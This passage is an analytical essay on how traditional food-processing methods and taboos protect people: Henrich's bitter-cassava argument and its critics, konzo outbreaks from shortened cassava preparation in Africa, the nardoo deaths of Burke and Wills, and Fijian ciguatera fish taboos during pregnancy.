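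### Henrich's argument from a harm that nobody sees

Henrich argues that a Tukanoan girl learning the method will rarely, if ever, see cyanide poisoning, because the method works. Even if it worked badly and some adults around her had swollen necks or trouble walking, she would have little reason to blame the cassava. Those adults, like everyone else, would have eaten it for years with no apparent effect.

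He then imagines a self-reliant mother who wants to save time. She concludes that the procedure is meant to remove the bitter taste, and tries leaving out some of the more tedious steps. She finds that a much shorter method removes the bitterness. Nobody vomits, and she has more time for her children. Years or decades later, her family begins to show symptoms of chronic poisoning. Her experiment was sensible, but it misled her because the bitterness disappears before the cassava is safe to eat.

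In a case like this, people who think for themselves do worse than people who copy every step. Henrich concludes that natural selection has favoured a tendency to trust inherited practices over one's own judgement. In his view, the practices improve because people copy their healthier and more successful neighbours.

The mother's mistake would be hard to detect. Suppose that in one village, 50 people stop doing the last steps and each then has a 2 per cent chance of falling ill over the next ten years, while another 50 follow the full method and face no risk. On average, one person would fall ill in that decade, and there is a 36 per cent chance (0.98^50) that nobody would. A single case of weak legs would be unlikely to persuade anyone to return to the full method.

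The same numbers are also a problem for Henrich's account of how the last steps came about. If one case in ten years is too little evidence for the mother to learn from, it is also too little for neighbours trying to copy the healthiest household. Such copying could have added or preserved the last steps only if the illness was much more common, or if the copying went on for a very long time.

### Would a shortcut really seem safe?

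The mother's error stays hidden only if the shorter method removes both the bitterness and the sudden sickness. Henrich writes that even boiling does this for bitter varieties, or at least reduces the bitterness, but McKey and colleagues write that simply cooking high-cyanide cassava does not reduce the risk of poisoning.

The chemistry gives some support to McKey and colleagues. *Determinação da toxicidade da mandioca pelo paladar das raízes "In Natura"* reports that when a panel tasted raw roots, the bitterness corresponded closely to the cyanide content. Pereira and Pinto attributed the taste mostly to the cyanogenic glucosides. If boiling leaves half of those compounds in the root, a very bitter root should still taste bitter. Whether it does may depend largely on the variety. A root with 120 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram would drop to 60, no more toxic than many sweet roots, but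 one with 500 would drop only to 250, two and a half times the usual limit for a sweet variety. The mother's mistake is easier to believe if she grates and washes the roots as usual and skips only the two-day wait.

It is also unclear how much the last steps contribute to the Tukanoans' good health. Nobody has observed konzo in South America, but McKey and colleagues note that many African methods remove about as much cyanide as the Amazonian ones, and that cassava foods from both continents contain residues. They think people in Amazonia may cope better with the residues because they eat a lot of fish, which supplies the sulphur the body needs to detoxify cyanide. They found no South American studies that measured cyanide or its breakdown products in people's blood or urine, so they could not say how much of the protection comes from the preparation and how much from the fish. If most of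 it comes from the fish, a family that skipped the wait might stay well as long as it had enough fish to eat.

### The reply of Mercier and Morin

Mercier and Morin answered Henrich in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* (2019). They agree that cassava processing is a good example of a technique that one person would struggle to invent, but they doubt that it is an example of blind imitation.

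The early steps, which involve the hard work, remove most of the bitterness and prevent violent sickness. Anyone can notice these effects, so a woman who stopped grating and washing her cassava would soon find out why her mother did it. Only the wait at the end, which removes a residue too small to taste, needs Henrich's explanation.

Mercier and Morin emailed Dufour to ask whether the wait affects the bread. She replied that it allows more fermentation, which produces the sourdough taste and more bread-like texture that Tukanoans prefer. People often commented on how well a particular woman made bread. So a woman who skipped the wait would learn of her mistake from her family's complaints at the next meal, rather than having to take it on faith. Dufour also described the last steps as "costly in time, but not effort". The quarter of a day that Henrich mentions goes mostly into scraping,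 grating and washing.

Mercier and Morin describe the wait as coming after boiling, but in Henrich's description the women boil only the liquid and just grate and wash the starch and fibre. If the starch and fibre still contain enough cyanide to taste bitter or upset the stomach, the wait has an obvious purpose, which further weakens the case for blind faith.

Mercier and Morin admit a gap in the taste explanation. Dufour called the liking for sour bread a strong *cultural* preference. Tukanoans might have kept the waiting step out of conformity and come to like sour bread because they grew up with it. Mercier and Morin propose having people from several cultures try bread made with and without the wait. If most prefer the fermented bread, its taste would be enough to explain why cooks wait.

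If outsiders instead disliked the sour bread, the result would settle less. A Tukanoan woman who likes it would still have a reason to wait two days, wherever her taste came from. Henrich could accept this quite easily, since a learned taste can protect people from a poison they know nothing about. In the same chapter, he discusses how children learn to enjoy chili peppers, despite the burn, because the people around them do.

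The two explanations predict different responses to a faster method that gives the same bread. Someone who follows every step out of trust should keep the wait, while someone who waits for the flavour should switch. If a cook could get the sourness and texture from another ingredient, she might bake the pulp on the first day, and the bread would taste right but contain more cyanide. She would then be misled by taste, as Henrich's imaginary mother was by the loss of bitterness.

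### Objections to the popular version

Many readers met Henrich's ideas through *Book Review* (2019), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex. In the version of the cassava story that then circulated, the Portuguese took the plant to Africa without the elaborate method of preparing it, and Africans have suffered from cyanide poisoning ever since. That version's lesson is that people should not reason their way out of a tradition.

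Benquo (2019) attacked this lesson in *Reason isn't magic*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong. He argued that nobody telling the story had counted the hours saved by simpler preparation, or the people who would have starved without a crop that grows where others fail. People today knowingly eat convenience food that probably shortens their lives, so a quicker method with some risk could be a reasonable choice. But Henrich describes people who have never heard of chronic cyanide poisoning, so they can't weigh that risk against the hours saved.

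Benquo also objects that the example compares perhaps a day of thought, by people who were just trying to get by, with centuries of accumulated trial and error, and that someone picked the case because reasoning does badly in it. This is a fair criticism of the popular lesson. Cassava can show that intelligent people may go wrong when they simplify a tradition, but we can't tell from one hand-picked case how often that happens, or how often the simplification is an improvement.

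In a comment under the essay, a reader, DirectedEvolution, argued that cassava poisoning is not hard to notice. In an outbreak reported by the US Centers for Disease Control, people became dizzy, vomited and fainted four to six hours after the meal. This shows that the poison doesn't always take decades to act, but Henrich's argument is about the slow harm that remains once the sudden kind is gone. DirectedEvolution, who had read the blog's review but not the book, also thought that Amazonians probably developed the method by deliberate tinkering and passed on what they had learned.

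Another commenter, fiddler, compared the cassava story to a just-so story. People can nearly always find a convincing explanation for a fact they already know, so finding one is weak evidence that the explanation is true. This applies to the taste explanation too, although Mercier and Morin at least asked Dufour a question whose answer could have contradicted it, since she might have said that the wait makes no difference to the bread.

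### Why grow the poisonous kind?

Bitter cassava takes hours a day to make safe. One reason people grow it instead of sweet varieties is that it can produce more food. Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why "Bitter" Cassava?*, compared high- and low-cyanide varieties in ten Tukanoan gardens and one control garden, and the high-cyanide varieties yielded more in both settings. They thought the most likely explanation was better resistance to insects or disease.

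Experiments on insects partly support this. High cyanide levels stop a South American burrowing bug from developing, and they probably also protect against disease, because the wounds the bug makes let infections into the root. The cyanide has no effect on a mealybug that specialises in cassava. McKey and colleagues, who review this work, found adequate experiments on only these two species. They add that farmers can leave the roots in the ground for long periods and dig them up as needed, and that bitter varieties survive this better because fewer animals and microbes attack them.

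The advantage may not hold everywhere. *Cyanide and cassava breeding* reports on trials in Nigeria, where root yield rose with cyanide content in only two of six breeding populations. The correlations were 0.20 and 0.26, which means that cyanide content was associated with only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in yield. The other four populations showed no correlation or a negative one. Different pests might explain the contrast with Amazonia, since cassava's important pests in Africa include specialised insects from South America and insects that spread viruses.

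In *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, Wilson and Dufour (2017) found that Tukanoan women chose a variety mainly for the dish they meant to make from it. The women seem to think less about yield, and Wilson and Dufour suggest they can do so because earlier growers had already selected plants that yield well. According to Mercier and Morin, toxic varieties appeal partly because they taste sweeter than the others after processing.

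Many Amazonian farmers grow sweet cassava instead. On five rivers in the Peruvian Amazon, Wooding and Payahua (2022), in *Ethnobotanical Diversity of Cassava (Manihot esculenta Crantz) in the Peruvian Amazon*, found 45 named varieties, and the roots they tested contained between 1 and 25 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram. McKey and colleagues point out that soils in western Amazonia are more fertile, so sweet cassava may yield enough there despite the pests. Small groups that move often would also find it hard to carry graters and griddles or to spare the time for processing. Some growers of sweet cassava welcome the animals that raid their gardens, because they can hunt them.

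### How the method might have begun

McKey and colleagues discuss a hypothesis in which early farmers started with sweet cassava, so nobody had to work out how to make a deadly root edible. Cassava roots spoil very quickly after harvest, but flour and bread keep, so people may have begun grating, draining and toasting sweet roots in order to store them. The treatment happened to remove cyanide, so farmers could keep a more toxic plant if it yielded well. Over many generations, the crop could become more poisonous while the food made from it stayed safe.

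On this account, the people who invented the main steps knew why they were doing them. They wanted food that would keep, and they could see that it did. But the hypothesis requires sweet varieties to have come first, which remains uncertain. Sweet and bitter varieties differ somewhat genetically, but by 2010 researchers had sampled too small an area to tell whether the two had separated long ago.

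Farmers have done much to shape the plant since then. In *Historic manioc genomes illuminate maintenance of diversity under long-lived clonal cultivation*, published in *Science*, Kistler, de Oliveira Freitas and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 500 genomes from modern plants, herbarium specimens and archaeological remains. They found that cassava has more genetic diversity than its wild relatives. Because farmers grow it from stem cuttings, which makes each new plant a clone of its parent, it would be expected to have little. A 2,000-year-old genome from Chile, described in the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology's *Ancient and Modern DNA Reveal How Traditional Farming Preserves Manioc's Genetic Diversity*, suggests that selection for diversity has become stronger over the past few thousand years.

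According to the University of Warwick's *Caterpillar gods and bridal gifts*, Waurá farmers in Brazil told researchers that they sometimes plant hardy, productive cassava close together in special plots to honour a caterpillar god called Kukurro. The plants cross and set seed, and the seedlings bring new combinations of genes into the crop. Brides also take cuttings to their husbands' villages, which spreads varieties around the region.

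The Waurá give a religious reason for the plots, but they also choose productive plants for them and can see what grows. An outsider who heard only about the caterpillar god might conclude that they did not know what the practice was good for. Similarly, the reason people give for a step in cassava processing may be only part of what they know about it.

### What a cook can notice

People cannot observe the chemistry of any step without a laboratory, but most steps also have effects that a cook can see or taste.

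| Step | Effect on the poison | What the cook can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Grating | Mixes linamarin with the enzyme that splits it | A pulp that she can wash and separate |
| Washing | Carries off dissolved cyanide | Less bitterness and no sudden sickness |
| Boiling the liquid | Drives off hydrogen cyanide | A drink that does not make people ill |
| Waiting two days | Probably gives enzymes and microbes longer to break down what is left | Sourer bread with a better texture |
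| Baking | Drives off more hydrogen cyanide | Bread that keeps |

A cook can't tell why grating has to come before heating, but she will quickly learn that whole boiled roots of a very bitter variety make people sick. The wait is the best candidate for a step whose health benefit nobody could discover from experience. A cook knows how it affects the bread, but she can't know whether skipping it might damage her children's nerves ten years later. Henrich is therefore probably right that the preparation keeps the Tukanoans safer than any method they could have worked out for themselves. But it doesn't follow that they wait out of faith, and the effect on the bread that Dufour describes is enough to explain why they do.

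Most of the evidence about why cooks wait comes from an anthropologist's observations of what people like. It would help to ask Tukanoan women what they think would happen if they baked the pulp on the first day, and whether any of them have tried it. Their answers could show whether they worry about illness, bad bread or what the neighbours would say.

How the method arose is harder to find out. European colonisation disrupted Amazonian societies so badly that McKey and colleagues doubt much of their earlier history can ever be reconstructed. Ancient DNA might eventually show whether sweet or bitter varieties came first. That would test the idea that processing began as a way to store food, but it could not show whether the first cook to leave the pulp for two days wanted sour bread, noticed that it made people less ill, or left it by accident.

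## Cassava in Africa and nardoo in Australia, eaten without the full preparation

Cassava reached Africa thousands of years after people in Amazonia domesticated it. In the best-studied African outbreaks of cyanide poisoning from cassava, people already had a preparation method that worked but cut it short. The BBC dates the root's arrival to the 17th century and suggests that poisoning persists because Africans are still learning how to prepare it, which may explain some cases.

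Methods of preparing cassava differ widely across Africa, partly because some places have little water. In northern Mozambique, people usually split the roots lengthwise and dry them on the ground for a couple of months. In western Congo, they soak the roots until soft, work them into a dough, wrap it in leaves and boil it. The paediatrician Thorkild Tylleskär (2017), in *Molekylärantropologisk forskning om konzo ad modum Hans Rosling*, recalls interrupting a lecture on Mozambique as a medical student because people in the Congolese village where he had lived prepared cassava completely differently. On Idjwi, an island in Lake Kivu, people dry the roots for four days, leave them in heaps to ferment for three, and dry them for another three. The variety suggests that communities invented or adapted their own methods, but we can't tell from it how many people fell ill while they did so.

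Cassava grows in soil too poor for other staples, survives drought, and keeps in the ground until a family needs it. It is often the last food left when other crops fail, so people depend on it most when hunger makes it hardest to wait for the roots to dry.

### Konzo

Konzo starts suddenly, sometimes during a long walk or a day's work, in someone who has eaten little but badly processed cassava for several weeks. Within a week both legs are stiff and weak. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, describe the damage as irreversible, although it does not normally get worse. Konzo mostly affects children over three and women of childbearing age. Banea, Bradbury and colleagues (2015), in *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC*, calculated from eight surveys that about 67 per cent of patients can walk without a stick, 26 per cent need one or two, and 7 per cent cannot walk.

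The name konzo comes from the Yaka people of Congo and means roughly "bound legs". It was also the name of a charm that hunters used to weaken the legs of animals in their pit traps. The charm was supposed to do the same to anyone who stole an animal from a trap, or to the thief's family. People who believed this could see the paralysis and still have no reason to suspect their food.

Published papers had reported 6,788 cases of konzo by 2009, about half of them in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and most of the rest in Mozambique. An unofficial estimate for 2000 was at least 100,000. The figures differ partly because konzo strikes poor and remote villages and health workers sometimes mistake it for polio. Baguma, Malembaka and colleagues (2021) report in *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis* that it usually disables 1 to 5 per cent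 of people in affected areas. In some Congolese villages, the figure reaches 20 per cent.

### The outbreak of 1981

In 1981, Hans Rosling, later famous for his lectures on global health, was a young doctor in Nacala, in northern Mozambique, when patients began arriving with paralysed legs. Doctors first suspected a virus. Rosling also worried about chemical weapons and sent his family away. A two-month search of the villages found more than 1,000 cases.

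The region was in a severe drought, so Rosling wondered whether hungry people had turned to some poisonous wild plant. People were reluctant to say what they were eating, because cassava was known as poor people's food. Through long interviews, he and his colleagues learned that families had left their cassava in the ground, hoping for rain. When they became too hungry to wait, they dug up a few plants and tried to make the roots edible the same day, skipping the usual months of drying. The BBC credits Rosling's colleague, the epidemiologist Julie Cliff, with solving the puzzle.

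The drought had also made the roots more poisonous. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* (Nhassico, Bradbury and colleagues, 2015) reports that cassava short of water produces two to four times as much linamarin as usual. Suppose a root normally contains 200 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram and full drying leaves a tenth of it, or 20 milligrams. If drought raises the content to 600 milligrams and a hurried method leaves half, the family eats food with 300 milligrams per kilogram, fifteen times the usual amount. A family that followed the traditional method exactly would still eat food with 60 milligrams per kilogram, three times the usual amount.

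Rosling took blood and urine samples back to Sweden, where chemists developed better ways to measure cyanide and thiocyanate, which the body makes from cyanide. The patients had extremely high levels of thiocyanate, but their healthy neighbours seemed to have been exposed to just as much cyanide. People who survive cyanide poisoning from other sources don't usually become paralysed either, so cyanide alone could not explain the disease.

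Konzo returned to Mozambique after doctors had identified the problem. *Konzo and continuing cyanide intoxication from cassava in Mozambique*, a 2011 review, reports over 600 cases in 1992–93 and over 100 in 2005. The 1992–93 outbreak came during and just after a war. According to ENN's *Konzo Associated with War in Mozambique*, food shortages forced families to eat bitter cassava after a single day of drying.

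### When people know the method but cannot afford it

High prices, like hunger, can lead people to shorten the preparation. Banea, Poulter and Rosling, in *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, studied two regions of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, that supplied the capital, Kinshasa. In Bandundu, where konzo was common, women had traditionally soaked the roots for four or five nights. In 1975 a new highway brought traders, who asked for roots soaked for only two or three nights because softer ones broke up on the lorries. When prices were good, many women soaked them for only one or two nights so that they could sell more.

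The women knew that these roots could cause dizziness, headaches and vomiting within hours. In individual interviews, only 3 of 50 said they soaked their own families' roots for fewer than three nights. But in group discussions, women said that during the dry season most families often ate the roots meant for sale. By then, health workers had told them about the suspected link with konzo, which made the subject embarrassing. Before that, they probably thought they were risking a day of sickness for the money, rather than paralysis.

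Banea, Poulter and Rosling found no shortcuts in the other region, Bas-Zaire, where nobody had reported outbreaks of konzo. Women there treated four nights of soaking as the minimum. They were less poor, and their cassava fetched a better price. They also ate it mainly as a steamed dough that requires soft, well-soaked roots, so hurrying would have spoiled the meal, much as a Tukanoan woman who skips the two-day wait gets worse bread.

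To find out how dangerous the shortcuts were, the researchers asked two women in Bandundu to process very bitter roots in three ways. They expected longer soaking and drying to leave less cyanide.

| Shortcut | Soaking | Drying | Cyanide left in the flour (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole roots | 24 hours | 4 days | 115 |
| Roots pounded into crumbs | 24 hours | About 5 hours | 26 |
| Roots pounded into crumbs | 45 hours | 8 hours | 185 |

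Crumbs from roots soaked for two nights contained about seven times as much cyanide as crumbs from roots soaked for one. Pounding speeds up the breakdown of linamarin, but the reaction almost stops once the pulp is dry. After two nights the roots were soft enough to squeeze out and pound easily, so the crumbs dried before the reaction had finished. The tougher roots soaked for one night made crumbs that stayed damp for longer. This was a small experiment with one variety, but it shows that a cook trying to make a shortcut safer could make it more dangerous. The researchers suggest "Stick to grandmother's methods" as advice for places like Bandundu.

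That advice is useless to someone who never learned the method. In a report from the Pulitzer Center, a Congolese man named Mugisho describes militias looting farms for sweet cassava and leaving the bitter roots behind. Families who fled took the bitter roots and ate them without soaking them long enough. He disliked the taste, but nobody knew the roots were dangerous. Someone could have taught these families about the danger, but they would still have needed somewhere safe to stay while the roots soaked. The women in Bandundu already knew that short soaking made people ill, so they needed more food, more money or a faster method.

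Some people take precautions even when they are starving. During a drought in Malawi, Manesi Levison, a 76-year-old grandmother, told a reporter that her family was starving and that the children sometimes went two days without food. TerraDaily reports that she boiled poisonous wild yams for eight hours and said the water had to be changed repeatedly. She knew that people had died from eating them. Her precaution took less than a day and protected against a harm she had heard of, whereas the full treatment in Mozambique took two months.

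### Why some villages escaped

Diet probably explains why equally exposed neighbours stayed healthy. In outbreaks in Mozambique, Congo and Tanzania, people of the same ethnic group living only 5 kilometres from badly affected villages had almost no konzo. They ate more protein, which the body needs to detoxify cyanide, including fish from the sea or Lake Victoria and forest animals. *A geographical cluster of konzo in Tanzania*, a 1992 survey, found 116 cases among 28,500 people. The fishing communities by the lake had none, while farming villages 5 kilometres away had up to 14 cases per 1,000 inhabitants.

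Families with plenty of fish may also be less hungry, and so have less reason to take shortcuts with their cassava. To separate the two explanations, Baguma and colleagues compared young konzo patients from Burhinyi, in eastern Congo, with healthy pupils from the same area and from Idjwi, where nobody had reported konzo. Urine tests showed high cyanide exposure in 82 per cent of the patients, 50 per cent of the healthy pupils in Burhinyi and 63 per cent of those on Idjwi. The groups differed much more in nutrition. About 55 per cent of the patients were severely underweight for their height, compared with 3 per cent of the healthy pupils in Burhinyi and 7 per cent on Idjwi.

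However, there were only 11 patients, and researchers measured them about ten years before they measured the healthy pupils. They also measured the patients after the paralysis began, so some may have become malnourished because they were disabled.

Banea, Bradbury and colleagues tried to express the two causes in a formula, using data from six Congolese villages:

%K = 0.06 × %T + 0.035 × %M

Here %K is the percentage of people with konzo, %T the percentage of children with high thiocyanate in their urine, and %M an index of malnutrition. In the village of Mangungu, where %T was 31 and %M was 53, the formula gives 3.7 per cent, close to the actual 3.2. In Mutombo it gives 5.3 per cent, but the actual figure was 2.0, perhaps because Mutombo had a health centre and clean water. Six villages are very few for fitting such a formula, and the malnutrition figures came only from households that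 already had konzo. Taken literally, the formula also predicts konzo in a malnourished village with no cyanide, so the paper restricts its use to places where both problems occur.

Even so, the evidence on diet supports McKey and colleagues' suggestion that fish helps protect people in Amazonia. On Idjwi, people with access to fish and other food have apparently escaped konzo despite considerable exposure to cyanide. We therefore cannot attribute the absence of konzo in Amazonia to processing alone.

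### A faster method, and who uses it

The *wetting method* removes cyanide from finished cassava flour. A woman puts the flour in a bowl, marks its level, and stirs in water. The level drops and then rises, and she stops adding water when it is back at the mark. She spreads the wet flour in a layer no more than a centimetre thick and leaves it for two hours in the sun or five in the shade. The water allows the remaining linamarin to break down, and the cyanide escapes as gas. The method adds hours rather than days, so hungry families are more likely to be able to use it.

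Banea, Bradbury and colleagues introduced it in the six Congolese villages in September 2013, a year in which 29 people there developed konzo. By the following July, the flour's average cyanide content had fallen from 19–41 milligrams per kilogram to 8–12, close to the World Health Organization's limit of 10. They found no new cases during the project. Every village received the training, so there was no comparison group, but thiocyanate in the children's urine also fell by more than half.

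Between 68 and 94 per cent of families in these villages used the method regularly. When Nhassico and colleagues taught it in three Mozambican villages, only 30 to 40 per cent of households used it in Acordos de Lusaka and Mujocojo, and fewer did in Cava. The three villages together had recorded only five new cases of konzo between 2006 and 2012. Nhassico and colleagues concluded that women had little incentive to do the extra work when almost nobody was falling ill.

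People take more care when they can see the harm, as droughts in Mozambique show. When people there start getting sick from cassava, many switch from sun-drying to heap fermentation, which roughly halves the cyanide in the flour, though not enough to prevent konzo in a drought. People tend to support a precaution less when they can't see the harm, even if the danger is certain to return with the next drought.

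Lack of incentive may not explain the whole difference, though. Each Congolese village had a committee of women who checked that households used the method every day, while the Mozambican villages had only occasional visits from outside. Cava had the most konzo of the three Mozambican villages, with 48 cases, but used the method least. Fewer women had been trained there, and Nhassico and colleagues mention possible difficulties in introducing the method. In Kay Kalenge, the first Congolese village to adopt the method, women were still using it five years later, although new cases had stopped. Konzo was still common in the surrounding district, which may have reminded them of the danger.

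### Harm without paralysis

Cyanide in cassava may also affect children who never develop konzo. Kashala-Abotnes, Sombo and colleagues (2018), in *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment*, tested 114 children under four in a part of Congo badly affected by konzo. None was on the local register of konzo patients. Children whose families had more cyanide in their flour did worse on tests of development, even after the researchers adjusted for nutrition and family circumstances. Because they tested each child only once, they could not show that cyanide caused the difference.

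In *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide*, Chen and Wu (2024) used these results to estimate the effect across the whole country. They assumed that each extra milligram of cyanide per kilogram of flour lowers a child's IQ by 0.19 points. At their median estimate of 12.5 milligrams, the loss is about 2.4 points. This would put roughly 1,600 more children in every 100,000 below an IQ of 70, the usual threshold for intellectual disability. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range that starts at zero. It also assumes that even tiny amounts do some harm, so flour at the World Health Organization's limit would still lower a child's IQ by 1.9 points.

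If the loss of two IQ points is real, it fits Henrich's argument about hidden harm better than konzo does. No parent could notice a loss that small, but villagers would notice if many people suddenly could not walk.

### Burke, Wills and the nardoo cakes

In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food at Cooper's Creek in central Australia on their way back from crossing the continent. The local Yandruwandha gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern that looks like clover. Burke then fell out with the Yandruwandha and drove them away by firing his pistol. The explorers found nardoo and made their own cakes, but they didn't know how to prepare it safely, as the Yandruwandha did. The cakes filled their stomachs, but the men kept getting weaker, and Burke and Wills died. King went to the Yandruwandha for help, and they kept him alive until a rescue party arrived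 months later.

The BBC blames thiaminase, an enzyme in nardoo that destroys vitamin B1, which the body needs to get energy from food. The Yandruwandha roasted the spores, ground them with water and exposed the cakes to ash, and each step made the food safer. Roasting first makes sense for nardoo because heat can disable an enzyme, but heating bitter cassava first is a mistake. Someone who knew how to prepare one plant could easily get the other wrong.

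Growing weaker on a full stomach fits a lack of vitamin B1, but it also fits starvation if the cakes were bulky and low in energy. The timing does not settle the question. The BBC reports that both men died within a week of making their own cakes, which would be too quick for thiaminase alone, since the body normally stores enough vitamin B1 for two or three weeks. But Wills's journal records that they found nardoo in the middle of May, about six weeks before they died, which is long enough for exhausted men to develop a serious deficiency or to starve.

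Scurvy, caused by a lack of vitamin C, is also possible, because they had been travelling since August 1860 with little fresh food. Several men in the expedition's supply party, who were not living on nardoo, died that autumn of an illness usually attributed to scurvy. But scurvy typically causes bleeding gums and bruising as well as weakness, and the BBC's account mentions only weakness.

King's survival fits all three explanations, since the Yandruwandha could have given him more calories and vitamins as well as safer nardoo. Thiaminase most likely made things worse for men who were already badly short of food. When Burke fired his pistol, he cut his party off from people who could have shown them how to prepare nardoo, and from whatever else those people ate with it.

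## Fijian food taboos, useful and needless

Cooks can make cassava and nardoo safe, but cooking fish doesn't remove the toxins that cause ciguatera, the most common form of fish poisoning. People who live on reef fish can protect themselves only by avoiding the kinds most likely to carry the toxins. On Yasawa Island in Fiji, women do this during pregnancy and breastfeeding because of *taboos*, prohibitions that people learn from one another and expect social or supernatural punishment for breaking. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, found that nearly all the women avoided the most poisonous species, and a minority also avoided foods that seem to be harmless.

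### Ciguatera on Yasawa Island

Single-celled algae on coral reefs produce the toxins. Small fish swallow the algae while grazing, larger fish eat the small ones, and the toxins build up in big predators such as barracuda and moray eels. *Poison Apple-like Fruit Ingestion*, a review that covers several tropical poisonings, notes that the toxins have no smell. Even in the risky species, most fish carry too little toxin to make anyone ill, so a family can eat barracuda many times without trouble.

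Ciguatera poisoning typically begins with vomiting and diarrhoea 6 to 12 hours after the meal, according to *Algal-dromes*, a paper on illnesses caused by algal toxins. Tingling, weakness and a burning feeling when touching cold things often follow within a day or two. Adults rarely die, but the toxins can harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. *First Confirmed Occurrence of Ciguatera Poisoning in the UK* puts the number of people affected worldwide at 10,000 to 50,000 a year.

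Henrich and Henrich worked in three villages, Teci, Dalomo and Bukama, each with 100 to 250 people. The villagers live on yams and cassava and get most of their protein from reef fish. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58 per cent had suffered fish poisoning, on average about twice each. The worst symptoms lasted about a week.

Victims usually survive and fall ill within a day, so they can often work out which fish was responsible, whereas harm to a foetus is much harder to trace to a meal. In the study's *Electronic Supplementary Information* (2010), 43 people named the fish behind their latest poisoning. The four most common answers were great barracuda, red snapper, rock cod and moray eel, which are also the most notorious carriers in the medical literature.

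### Which foods the women avoid

Henrich and Henrich asked mothers in all three villages which foods they avoided. The women first listed foods freely, then went through a checklist of 17 items, from moray eels to yams and fruit. More than 87 per cent avoided each of five items during pregnancy: rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark and sea turtle, all of which can be poisonous. Between 13 and 37 per cent avoided each of octopus, porcupine fish, freshwater eel, spices and the meat of land animals, and fewer than 5 per cent avoided any of the other seven. In their own lists, most women also mentioned red snapper, which was not on the checklist.

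These taboos deprive women of valuable food. The species they avoid made up about 17 per cent of the weight of spear-fishing catches sampled over a year, and people prize turtle and moray eel. Some women relax the rules when they are breastfeeding and need more food. The share avoiding shark fell from 87 to 52 per cent, and the share avoiding turtle from 90 to 30 per cent. Henrich and Henrich suggest that women drop these two taboos because shark and turtle are the least toxic of the five species, but acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the results.

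### Whether the taboos prevent poisoning

To see whether the taboos work, Henrich and Henrich asked 75 women about their 269 pregnancies and every case of fish poisoning they had had. They then compared how often the women were poisoned at different times of life.

| Period of adult life | Poisonings per year | Fall from the usual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 0.070 | |
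| Pregnant | 0.043 | 39% |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 | 31% |
| Breastfeeding | 0.027 | 61% |

According to the paper's abstract, poisonings fall by 30 per cent during pregnancy and 60 per cent during breastfeeding. The 30 per cent is close to the figure for the last 28 weeks of pregnancy, which measures the taboos' effect more fairly than the figure for the whole pregnancy. Many women feel sick in the first three months and avoid all fish, so the whole-pregnancy figure also counts poisonings that nausea prevented.

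Henrich and Henrich caution that the comparison does not prove that the taboos caused the fall in poisoning, because other things also change when a woman is pregnant or breastfeeding. They could not compare women who kept the taboos with women who did not, because almost everyone kept them. As evidence that the taboos did reduce poisoning, they point out that breastfeeding women crave fish and need more food, yet are poisoned least often.

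That last result also doesn't quite fit their explanation. Women keep fewer taboos while breastfeeding than while pregnant, so if only the taboos mattered, the rate should have been higher. Henrich and Henrich suggest that pregnancy makes women more sensitive to toxins and that their resistance recovers afterwards.

The numbers are also small. The women had spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant, or about 200 years in total. They would have had about 14 poisonings at the usual rate and about 9 at the lower rate. They also had to remember when each poisoning happened, sometimes many years later, and a few wrong dates could noticeably change the result.

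The statistical test makes the difference look more certain than it is. It compares each woman's poisoning rate in pregnancy with her rate in the rest of her adult life. Even if the risk never changed, about four in five women would have no poisoning during 2.7 years of pregnancy, while many would have had one in the much longer rest of their adult lives. Most women would therefore seem safer when pregnant.

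### Learning from mothers and wise women

Henrich and Henrich asked the women how they had learned what to avoid in pregnancy. Across the three villages, 77 per cent mentioned their mothers, 61 per cent their grandmothers and 37 per cent their mothers-in-law. Under 5 per cent mentioned their own experience, and all of these women had also learned from other people.

In Teci and Dalomo, 31 per cent also mentioned elders outside the close family, and 23 per cent mentioned *yalewa vuku*, or "wise women", whom people respect for their knowledge of medicine, birth and child care. When Henrich and Henrich asked everyone over the age of seven in these two villages to name the wise women, one person received 60 nominations, nearly twice as many as the next, and 111 people received none. Older people and those with a reputation for knowing about medicinal plants received more nominations.

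A rule would not last long if women could learn it only from their mothers. If each daughter of a mother who knows the rule has a 5 per cent chance of failing to learn it, only 36 per cent of women would still know it after 20 generations (0.95^20). But if one in three of the women who missed the rule at home later learns it from a wise woman, the share who know it settles at about 91 per cent, provided that the wise women themselves keep the rule. Most women then learn the rule from their mothers, which takes little effort, and a little learning from respected people makes up for the failures at home.

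Copying healthy and successful people can also improve the rules, as in Joseph Henrich's account of cassava. But learners can't tell which habits helped those people. Someone who wants to hunt like the best hunter may copy how he makes his arrows, how early he gets up and the prayers he says before leaving. Harmless habits and mistaken beliefs can also spread this way.

It is less clear that copying respected women could have created the fish taboos. The difference between 0.070 and 0.043 poisonings a year is about one poisoning prevented in every 50 pregnancies, and not every poisoning harms the baby, so a woman who kept the taboos would hardly look healthier or more successful than one who didn't. The cassava account has the same problem, although copying over many generations can amplify a small advantage.

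A simpler possibility is that people knew which fish made adults ill and assumed that these fish would be worse for a baby. That could explain the taboos on barracuda, red snapper, rock cod and moray eel. It explains the taboos on sharks and turtles less well, because the villagers do not class them as poison fish. But many women also told Henrich and Henrich that they avoid "big fish", or fish so large that people have to slice them with a bush knife. This rule covers sharks and turtles. It is also a fairly good guide to ciguatera, even for someone who knows nothing about algae, because the toxins build up in large predators.

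The women disagreed about what the taboos prevent. Some said that eating shark gives the baby rough skin, or that moray eel gives it smelly joints. Others didn't know, because they had never heard of anyone eating the fish while pregnant, and a few said nothing would happen. About two-thirds of mothers could name a case or two in which breaking a taboo had harmed a baby, but these were often the same few stories with different details. Most expected a woman who broke a taboo to be scolded but not punished by the gods.

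### Octopus and freshwater eel

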